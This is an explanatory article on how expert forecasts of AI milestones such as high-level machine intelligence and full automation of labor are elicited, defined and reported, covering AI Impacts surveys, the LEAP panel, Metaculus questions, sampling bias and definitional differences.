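# How expert forecasts of AI milestones are elicited and framed

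## What a forecast of an AI milestone is and who makes them

A forecast of an AI milestone is an estimate of how likely AI is to reach a stated capability, or have a stated effect on the world, by a given date. Milestones range from narrow tasks such as folding laundry to doing all the work that people now do. No well-tested model produces these forecasts, so they depend at least partly on human judgement. Academic researchers, trained forecasters, interested amateurs and AI company staff all make them, and policy researchers offer them to governments for use in planning.

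Forecasts published in 2026 for similar-sounding events differ by some seventy years. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, combined the answers of some 1,580 AI researchers and estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the date from the same survey was 2098, the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s. They also noted that some leaders of AI companies expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within one to four years. The review takes AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work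 at or above human level. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of the 103 researchers whom the publication Cybernews polled in October 2026 said that AGI already exists. Cybernews had defined it as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

Some of this spread comes from disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But 2042 and 2098 both come from one survey in one month, and knowing what kind of thing a forecast is helps explain how that can happen.

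### Probabilities spread over dates

Suppose a forecaster gives these answers about some milestone (the numbers are invented):

| By the end of | 2030 | 2034 | 2040 | 2055 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the milestone has arrived | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

A line through these points is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. The curve never falls. If T is the unknown year of arrival, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), and the chance of arrival within a window is the curve's height at the end of the window minus its height at the start. Here the chance of arrival between the end of 2034 and the end of 2040 is F(2040) − F(2034) = 25%.

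The curve can also be read from a probability to a year, which gives a quantile. Here the 10% quantile is 2030 and the 50% quantile, or median, is 2040. Headlines usually report the median. The last 10% of the probability lies beyond 2100 and covers both a very late arrival and no arrival at all. This is one reason to prefer medians to averages in this field, since there is no average date if the forecast gives some probability to "never".

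A median alone leaves out most of the forecast. The forecaster above expects the milestone around 2040 but gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and someone preparing for it may care more about the earlier date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, similarly reports two dates from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, with a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

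The curve also determines how a consistent forecaster should update if the milestone has not arrived. If 2030 ends without it, the 10% probability assigned to the years up to then drops to zero, and the remaining 90% is rescaled to 100%. The probability of arrival by 2040 becomes (50 − 10) / 90, or about 44%, and the median moves to roughly 2043 (if the curve is straight between the points). With no other news, the passing of time moves the median later. So when a group's median moves earlier from one year to the next, either its members have learned something that changed their minds or different people have answered.

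Averaging a group's forecasts hides how much its members disagree. Suppose ten people all hold the curve above, while in another group of ten, five are certain the milestone will arrive before 2030 and five are certain it will not arrive this century. Both groups average 50% by 2040, but everyone in the first group is unsure, while everyone in the second is certain and half of them are badly wrong.

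For this reason Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of individual curves behind their average, and those curves differ widely. They also warn that the band around the average shows only how precisely the survey estimates the average respondent's view. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people took part, not because their predictions had converged. The Cybernews poll has the opposite limitation. It sorted researchers into brackets ("already exists", "within two years", "three to five years" and so on), which shows how much they disagree but not how sure each one is. About 66% of them chose a bracket that ends within five years, but that figure is a share of researchers, not a probability.

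### Targets, scenarios and warnings

Readers often mistake several other kinds of statements about the future of AI for forecasts. For example, a company that announces it will have an automated researcher by a certain year has set a target. The announcement is evidence of what the company is trying to do, and it may lead the company's staff to work faster, but it doesn't include a probability of success.

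A scenario is a description of events that somebody considers possible and worth preparing for. Sarma and colleagues would like governments to use AGI forecasts mainly as scenarios. They compare this to the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. This is sensible advice for contingency plans, but it works less well for budgets, because a planner who can afford to prepare for only two scenarios out of ten needs at least a rough ranking of their likelihood.

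Warnings are the hardest to separate from forecasts, as the public argument of September 2026 showed. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, as writing that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". This gives a deadline but no probability, since "could" is compatible with almost any number. The Czech site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, without a deadline. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave both a probability, above 10%, and a deadline, within the next decade. His statement is a minimal forecast because it gives only one point on a curve of probability over time. However, the summary at the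 top of the L.A. Times article changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which brings the deadline forward by about six years.

Researchers also issue warnings of this kind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) states that full automation of AI research within a few years "should be taken seriously", and supports this with measurements of how much research work AI systems already do. This judgement is a reason to prepare, but nobody will be able to score it afterwards, because it is consistent with a probability of either 5% or 60%.

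### Where the forecasts come from

Surveys of researchers are the oldest source of forecasts and still the one newspapers quote most readily. The organisers write to a defined population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in the past year, and each person answers once, alone, in about 15 minutes. Respondents know the technology but have no particular training in forecasting. Katja Grace, who has led the AI Impacts surveys since 2016, advises readers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to treat the answers as rough estimates.

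In standing panels and tournaments, a recruited group answers questions over weeks or years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in this work, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists and compares their views with those of the general public. Many of the questions are about quantities that someone will later measure. For example, the median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030.

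On open platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability, and written rules define in advance what counts as the event. Prediction markets work similarly, but with money at stake. Because participants can update at any time, these forecasts reflect news within days, whereas the survey that AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 came out in September 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that forecast dates for reaching capability thresholds like those on Metaculus have moved from about fifty years away to about five, counted from 2025.

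Practitioners' models start from a measured quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power used to train AI systems or the length of task they can complete. The modeller extends the trend and argues that the milestone will arrive when the trend reaches some level. The AI Futures Project dates its "automated coder" this way. Such measurements are plentiful. For example, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes a report from Anthropic that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of November 2026. The weak point is the step from the measured quantity to the milestone, because people could still be making most of the decisions even if AI writes most of the code.

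Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. This holds to the extent that the methods are independent, but researchers who fill in surveys read the same news as prediction-market traders. The invitation to the AI Impacts survey also links to earlier rounds, so respondents can look up the last date before giving a new one, though it is unknown how many do.

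### The surveys since 2009

By January 2015, AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on when human-level AI would arrive, each with a slightly different definition of it. Baum and colleagues had surveyed AI experts in 2009, Sandberg and Bostrom in 2011, and Müller and Bostrom in 2012 and 2013. Results could be compared over time only once AI Impacts began repeating nearly identical questions. Its first round, in 2016, had 352 respondents, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Other researchers continued to run separate surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), for example, reports a survey of machine learning researchers from late 2019.

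In the table, HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) is the "every task" milestone and FAOL (full automation of labor) is the "every occupation" milestone. The table gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance of reaching each milestone at 50%.

| Fielded | Survey or panel | Who was asked, and sample | Headline or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 and 2012/13 | Baum and colleagues; Müller and Bostrom | AI experts | Arrival of human-level AI |
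| 2016 | AI Impacts survey | 352 authors at two conferences | HLMI 2061, FAOL 2136 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Machine learning researchers | Near-term milestones and human-level machine intelligence |
| 2022 | AI Impacts survey | 738 authors at two conferences | HLMI 2060, FAOL 2164 |
| 2022 | XPT | Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and subject experts | Risks to humanity, AI among them |
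| 2023 | AI Impacts survey | 2,778 authors at six venues | HLMI 2047, FAOL 2116 |
| 2024 | AI Impacts survey | 1,580 authors at six venues | HLMI 2042, FAOL 2098 |
| From 2025 | LEAP | Experts, monthly, with the public for comparison | Generative AI assists 18% of US work hours in 2030 (public: 10%) |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's account, which gives 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey. The table uses 2060, the date given by Grace and colleagues, who ran that survey.

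Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved by one year while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so the two dates gave quite different impressions of what researchers were learning. Both dates then moved much earlier in the 2023 survey. The shift does not seem to be the result of AI Impacts widening its invitations from two venues to six that year, since Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues held similar opinions. The researchers had changed their minds, and ChatGPT had launched in the year before the survey.

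### From a belief to a headline

AI Impacts produced the 2047 date in its 2023 survey in four steps. It first contacted recent authors at six leading venues, about 15% of whom took part. It defined the event as machines being capable of every task, whether or not anybody would adopt them. It then asked for forecasts, and each of the 1,714 people who answered the question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Finally, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that fitting and averaging both require judgement, so another analyst could draw a different curve from the same replies.

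Newspapers printed one year from that curve. Even careful organisers can misreport a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented one LEAP result as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress. The panel had actually predicted what share of its own members would later pick that scenario as the closest match to events, and the average prediction was 23%. The institute changed the wording after a reader objected, as the comments under *Introducing LEAP* show.

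The 2047 date also depends on a condition that most retellings omit. Respondents were asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so a war or a long halt to research would void the forecast without proving it wrong. Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to include more conditions, and more useful ones, because knowing only that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance.

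The last step is to check forecasts against events, but a single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance and it happens, the forecaster may have been careless, or something unlikely may have happened. Only a long run of forecasts can show which, since about one in ten of the events rated at 10% should happen. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved AGI forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Some forecasts of nearer milestones can already be checked. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of actual progress. By his scoring, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

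## How the experts are chosen and who is missing

AI Impacts invites everyone who meets a simple rule and surveys those who respond, while the Forecasting Research Institute chooses the members of LEAP itself. Each method leaves out different people, which changes the forecast for some questions.

### Inviting every recent author

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them. The December 2024 survey went to people who had published at the same venues in 2023. The numbers for that survey come from Portfolio, and AI Impacts gives the same final count in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

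| | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses contacted | 20,066 | 19,874 |
| Responses | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Reported response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |

The two response rates are not quite comparable, because AI Impacts calculated the 15% after removing 1,607 failed addresses. If every address is counted, the rate fell from about 14% to about 10%. In the later survey, the team also discarded nearly a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake.

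Low response rates are normal for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%. The expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

The rule prevents AI Impacts from selecting respondents for their opinions, and it allows another team to rebuild the list. But it defines expertise broadly. A doctoral student who contributed to one paper gets the same invitation as the head of a laboratory, and the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. Cybernews used a looser standard in its October 2026 poll. According to Playtech, the poll accepted researchers who had contributed to any kind of AI paper, including preprints, which have not been peer reviewed.

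### Who replies

Participation bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't, can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, with a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% bracket, while the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey had said 5%. Self-selection is probably not the only reason for the gap, since the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced for another two years. Still, people who choose to attend such an event are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks.

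Participation in the AI Impacts survey was also voluntary, and about 85% of the people emailed did not take part. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, such as human extinction. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6%, if every non-respondent disagreed with them, to about 91%, if every non-respondent agreed.

Neither extreme is plausible. If people with this view were instead twice as likely to reply as people without it, and p is their true share, then their share among respondents would be 2p / (2p + 1 − p). Setting that equal to the headline figure of 38% gives a p of about 23%, which is considerably lower but still a large minority.

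AI Impacts tried to keep any such difference small. Before the main mailing, it offered 5% of the list $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered another 5% nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer. The invitation also described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". However, it named some of the organisers and their affiliations, and the earlier surveys had received a lot of press coverage, so a curious recipient could have guessed that questions about extinction were coming.

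The researchers then used public information to compare 369 people who had replied with 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These imbalances distort the result only where the groups disagree, and they mostly agreed. The main exception was region. Respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. By a rough calculation, giving Asia its full weight would make the combined date less than a year earlier. Grace and colleagues also found that neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on HLMI dates. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the groups they compared had only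 36 to 65 people each and individual answers vary greatly.

Comparisons like these can't show what the non-respondents think. Two researchers of the same age, sex and nationality may worry about AI to very different degrees, and the worried one may be more willing to answer. To check for this, the survey asked respondents how much they had already thought about the subject. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Grace and colleagues conclude that few respondents treat the future of AI as an ideological issue.

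This is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows the equivalent figure for non-respondents. If it were 3%, people with a strong interest would still be heavily over-represented. They also tend to give different answers. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% for extinction or a similar outcome, against 5% for those who had thought little. Another table in the paper suggests a far wider gap on extremely bad outcomes, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving them more than a 10% chance. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the 38% for the whole sample, so the difference in medians is safer to use.

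Changes in the response rate also make the surveys harder to compare over time. Between the last two surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier, while the response rate fell by about a quarter. If the researchers who dropped out were mostly those who expected slow progress, part of that shift came from the change in respondents rather than from researchers revising their forecasts.

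Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who doubt that AI will amount to much are less likely to make a career of it, so fewer of them are invited to take part. This bias would remain even if everyone invited replied.

### Picking a panel

LEAP started with 339 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the members as leading AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with forecasters who have performed well.

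Choosing panelists individually brings in people who never publish at AI conferences, such as economists who study employment. The same people answer each time unless they leave the panel, so a change in the median forecast mostly reflects people changing their minds.

The drawback is that the panel does not represent any larger population, and the organisers choose the mix of professions. When professions disagree, that choice can determine the result. Suppose every computer scientist on a panel expects a milestone in 2035 and every economist expects it in 2050. With 60 computer scientists and 40 economists, the median is 2035, and with the numbers reversed it is 2050. Selecting for prominence may also bias the panel, since some people become prominent by making bold predictions.

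Organisers can reduce this problem by reporting each group separately. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and many of them were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and was committed to pursuing it. The other two were members of a Greek association of published AI researchers and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. A single average over all four would depend heavily on how many people replied from each.

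A third approach is to require qualifications. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Nearly all of its 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 85% had produced at least three substantial works on it. Only 8% of those who gave a region were from Asia. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave a region had studied in Asia as undergraduates. The Delphi study was about the importance of risks, not dates, but a panel with its membership would probably give later dates for HLMI than the AI Impacts sample, because a smaller share of its members come from Asia, the region whose researchers expect HLMI soonest.

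### Staff of the frontier laboratories

People who work on the most advanced AI systems are scarce in all these samples. Only 4% of the Delphi participants who named an employer worked at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models). According to Portfolio, the team that ran the December 2024 survey thinks its sample probably contains too few frontier-company employees, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Industry researchers who do publish were also less likely to reply in 2023.

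Adding the missing staff to the sample would change the average forecast little. If they made up another 5% of the sample and expected HLMI 15 years earlier than everyone else, the average would move by less than a year. A better reason to consult them is that they work with models before release and see internal measurements, such as how much of the company's code its own AI writes. This knowledge helps considerably in forecasting the next year or two, but much less in forecasting a milestone in the 2040s, which may depend on research that nobody has started.

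Employees of frontier AI companies, however, have money at stake. They often own shares, whose value depends partly on investors believing that very capable AI is near. That is a good reason to discount what they say, but it doesn't prove that owning shares caused their beliefs, since people who already expected AI to arrive soon are more likely to apply for jobs at these companies.

The evidence on how far the views of academic and industry researchers differ is patchy. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the two groups gave the same median probability of extremely bad outcomes, 5%, and nearly the same for extremely good ones (10% for academics and 12.75% for industry). But the survey's "industry" category covers every company whose staff publish, so the result is weak evidence about researchers at the frontier laboratories. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence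 Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which those in academia were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the laboratories.

The gap is clearer for the companies' leaders, who expect much more progress than the median LEAP expert. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the panel's median forecast of 2% growth in white-collar employment by 2030 with some industry leaders' predictions of at least 10–20% unemployment by then. The comparison is loose, since white-collar jobs could grow while unemployment rose among other workers. Leaders also choose which predictions to make in public, whereas panel members have to answer the questions they are given.

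Reporting laboratory staff's forecasts separately keeps good information that would be lost by excluding them, without hiding their stake in the outcome as mixing them in would. It also makes it possible to check their record. In Todd's comparison, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than their incentives would suggest.

### What makes someone an expert

Knowing a field and forecasting it are different skills, and Grace and colleagues note that specialists in other subjects have often forecast badly. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but generally aren't AI specialists, and they earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions over short periods. The table lists some of the differences that researchers have measured between groups.

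| Survey or panel | Question | Groups compared | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts; superforecasters | 3%; 0.38% |
| LEAP | Share of US rideshare trips in autonomous vehicles at the end of 2030 | Experts; the public | 20%; 12% |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Share of people expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | AI experts; US adults | 56%; 17% |

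The XPT gap is the hardest to interpret. Superforecasters may have been right to give a low probability to something that has never happened, or they may have known too little about the technology. There were also few AI experts, and the uncertainty around their median ranges from about 0.5% to 10%. Specialists in general existential risk gave a higher figure, 4.75%, but people may choose that career because they already think the danger is serious.

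Knowledge of AI helps most with questions that are mainly technical, such as whether a well-funded laboratory could build a robot that folds laundry. The AI Impacts surveys ask about feasibility rather than adoption, so most of their questions are of this kind. The number of driverless taxi rides in 2030 also depends on regulators, insurers and the price of cars, and people who publish machine learning papers have no special insight into those. LEAP asks many questions about adoption, so it needs a mixed panel more than the AI Impacts surveys do.

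Carefully selected experts still disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that LEAP's experts estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

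## How the milestone is defined

Human-level AI has no agreed test, whereas experts agree on what counts as solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Each organisation that forecasts human-level AI therefore writes its own definition. The table compares five of these definitions. Those of HLMI and FAOL come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and LEAP's definition of AGI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the panel's survey of April and May 2026. The last two come from Metaculus questions.

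| Milestone | Scope of tasks | Quality bar | Cost limit | Physical work | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Included by implication | Feasibility |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Included by implication | Feasibility |
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times the cost of human labour | Excluded | The system must be on sale, but nobody has to use it |
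| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Four tests, from conversation to a video game | A pass mark for each test | None | Excluded | A demonstration, or a credible claim by the developer |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Several tests, including a harder conversation and assembling a model car | A pass mark for each test | None | Included | A demonstration, a credible claim by the developer, or a committee's vote |

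HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL applies the same standard to occupations. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Neither definition specifies whether the machines must beat average human workers or the best ones. Both refer to machines in the plural, so thousands of specialised machines could together count as HLMI, whereas LEAP and Metaculus require a single system.

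The Forecasting Research Institute set a more exact standard. The AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise if people later get better at their jobs by using AI. But the AI may fall short on up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. In a job with twenty tasks, a person could still be doing two of them, so AGI in this sense would not necessarily eliminate any job.

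Other accounts of this definition differ from one another, perhaps because the institute's own post contains two versions. In a footnote, the institute describes AGI more briefly as a commercial system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, and the footnote omits the cost limit. The table uses the full criteria from the main text.

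Metaculus defines its milestones by tests. An early version of the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four:

- passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, at the level of a competition called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- scoring at least 90% on a Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns;
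- reaching the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

One system has to do all of this, and it has to be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. Metaculus first called this milestone artificial general intelligence and later renamed it "weakly general AI". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* gives the terms of the harder question. They include assembling a model car and passing an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to expose the machine. A single successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test.

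### Every task or every occupation

The best evidence that wording matters comes from comparing the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts has asked about both in all four of its surveys. The table shows the year each combined forecast reaches 50%. The last column divides the number of years until FAOL by the number of years until HLMI, both counted from the year of the survey. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

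| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap in years has narrowed since 2022, but the forecast dates for both milestones have also moved closer to the present. As a ratio, the gap has grown with every survey.

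Taken literally, the definitions imply that FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Suppose machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines can then do all of it, and the same goes for every other occupation. So reaching HLMI means reaching FAOL as well. The reverse doesn't quite hold, since some tasks may belong to no occupation. FAOL also requires only that suitable machines "could be built", while HLMI requires machines that can do the work. A forecaster who makes the same assumptions about the future in both cases should therefore accept, for every year t:

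P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The survey results are the other way round by more than half a century.

Readers seldom learn the later date, which is the one for full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or FAOL. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

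### Why the two dates differ

AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of researchers. It also appears in the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulated, so it doesn't come from the curve-fitting. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Those asked for the probability of arrival within 20 years gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

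The remaining possible explanations are differences in how AI Impacts asked the questions and in how respondents understood them. The surveys have not tested these separately, since the HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways at once. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap, and according to Portfolio, the researchers still found its size unclear after the 2024 survey. But some of the published numbers provide indirect evidence.

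Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars or bans. This probably explains some of the gap but not most of it. When Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 curves with the original method, FAOL reached 20% in 2051, when HLMI stood slightly above 50%. The missing assumption could explain that whole difference only if respondents saw about a 60% chance that some disruption would still be holding automation back in 2051 (since 40% of 50% is 20%), which seems far too high.

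Respondents also answered the FAOL question after several others. They first forecast when machines could fully take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and forecast when that would happen. Someone who has just given a late date for one of the last occupations is unlikely to give a much earlier date for all occupations.

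"Every task" includes the hardest tasks, but the HLMI question did not draw attention to them. Another result from 2023 suggests that respondents may have overlooked them. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years, which is three years later than the forecast for HLMI. If solving such problems is among the tasks of human workers, HLMI cannot arrive before AI can solve them. This is only weak evidence, because the difference is small and only about 250 people answered each question about a specific task.

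Grace and colleagues suggest two possible misreadings, based on their experience of testing questions. Some people may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may forecast when employers will replace their staff, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The occupations that respondents named as among the last to be automated are evidence against physical work being the main obstacle. Computing and mathematics, which includes the respondents' own profession, was the largest category, with 91 answers. The sciences followed with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and the arts, sports and media with 39. If respondents had been thinking mainly of the difficulty of physical work, the building trades should have ranked higher.

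Adamczewski found that individual FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. HLMI forecasts don't show such a strong split. The clusters could have formed because some people misread the FAOL question, but they could also reflect a real disagreement about whether machines can ever take over some jobs.

Respondents may also have been right to treat tasks and occupations differently, and Grace and colleagues call the relationship between the two debatable. A job involves deciding what to do next, noticing when instructions don't fit the situation and keeping a project on course for months. A machine that can draft any contract on request cannot necessarily run a law practice. On this view, machines could do every task on a list years before they could replace the person who decides which tasks need doing.

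This account of what respondents had in mind is plausible, but it creates a problem for the HLMI date. Human workers also run projects for months, so "every task" includes that work. If respondents left it out, 2042 is their forecast for a less demanding milestone, and newspapers overstate what researchers expect when they present 2042 as the date when machines will do everything better than people.

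The 2023 survey contained one more estimate of when AI will reach human level. Respondents judged how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated those rates and got a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far from the 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL). However, HLMI requires success in every area, so its date depends on the slowest area, not the median one.

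AI Impacts could run a fairly cheap direct test by asking one random group about FAOL without the preceding occupations and another with the added assumption that science continues undisturbed, then comparing their answers with those to the usual version.

### Broad milestones and exact tests

Even if everyone agreed on what HLMI means, nobody could name the day it arrived, because nobody can check every task. Forecasting platforms need to know when to close a question and score the answers, so they write resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether and when an event has happened. In the early version of the easier Metaculus question, either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers is enough. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle it by majority vote. The official date is the day someone first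 publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the vote happens later.

The drawback of exact rules is that they rely on tests that stand in for the ability people care about, and an AI system can pass such a test without having that ability. A student who does well in a mathematics exam can usually solve similar problems elsewhere, but if the exam questions were in a language model's training data, the model may simply have memorised the answers. To guard against this, the Metaculus question at first allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A later version dropped the limit, possibly because outsiders could rarely check it.

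Requiring a single system is a better safeguard. Four separate programs could each pass one test without any of them being general, whereas a system that passes all four and can discuss what it is doing probably has other abilities too. But developers could still train one model for these particular tests, and passing them would then be little evidence of how well it would do other work, such as accounting.

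Proxies can also delay a question's resolution. A system might do an accountant's whole job without anyone ever testing it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, since companies have little commercial reason to train their models on an old Atari game. The question would stay open even though AI already had the capability that most readers associate with general AI. A forecaster on Metaculus therefore has to predict both what AI will be able to do and whether anyone will demonstrate it.

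LEAP defines AGI broadly and asks whether, before 2100, more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. This avoids narrow tests, but it means forecasters have to predict what the panel will think. A forecaster who is certain that AGI will exist by 2045 might still expect panellists to argue about it until 2050. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* traces the misreported LEAP result on rapid AI progress to a similar confusion between what will happen and what panellists will think, although the majority rule is at least explicit in the AGI question.

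The median expert on the panel put the chance of such a majority at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A headline giving only 2050 leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel won't agree this century.

The LEAP date is also later than the HLMI date of 2042, although LEAP's AGI is easier to reach in several respects because its definition excludes physical work, allows some failures and lets the AI cost more than human labour. AI Impacts asked a different group of people more than a year earlier, and the need for a majority probably adds some delay. Even so, the forecast with the more demanding definition does not always have the later date.

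### One system, several verdicts

Whether an AI system has reached a milestone depends heavily on how the milestone is defined. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an example. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, added the model to its results in May 2026. The model succeeded about 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours.

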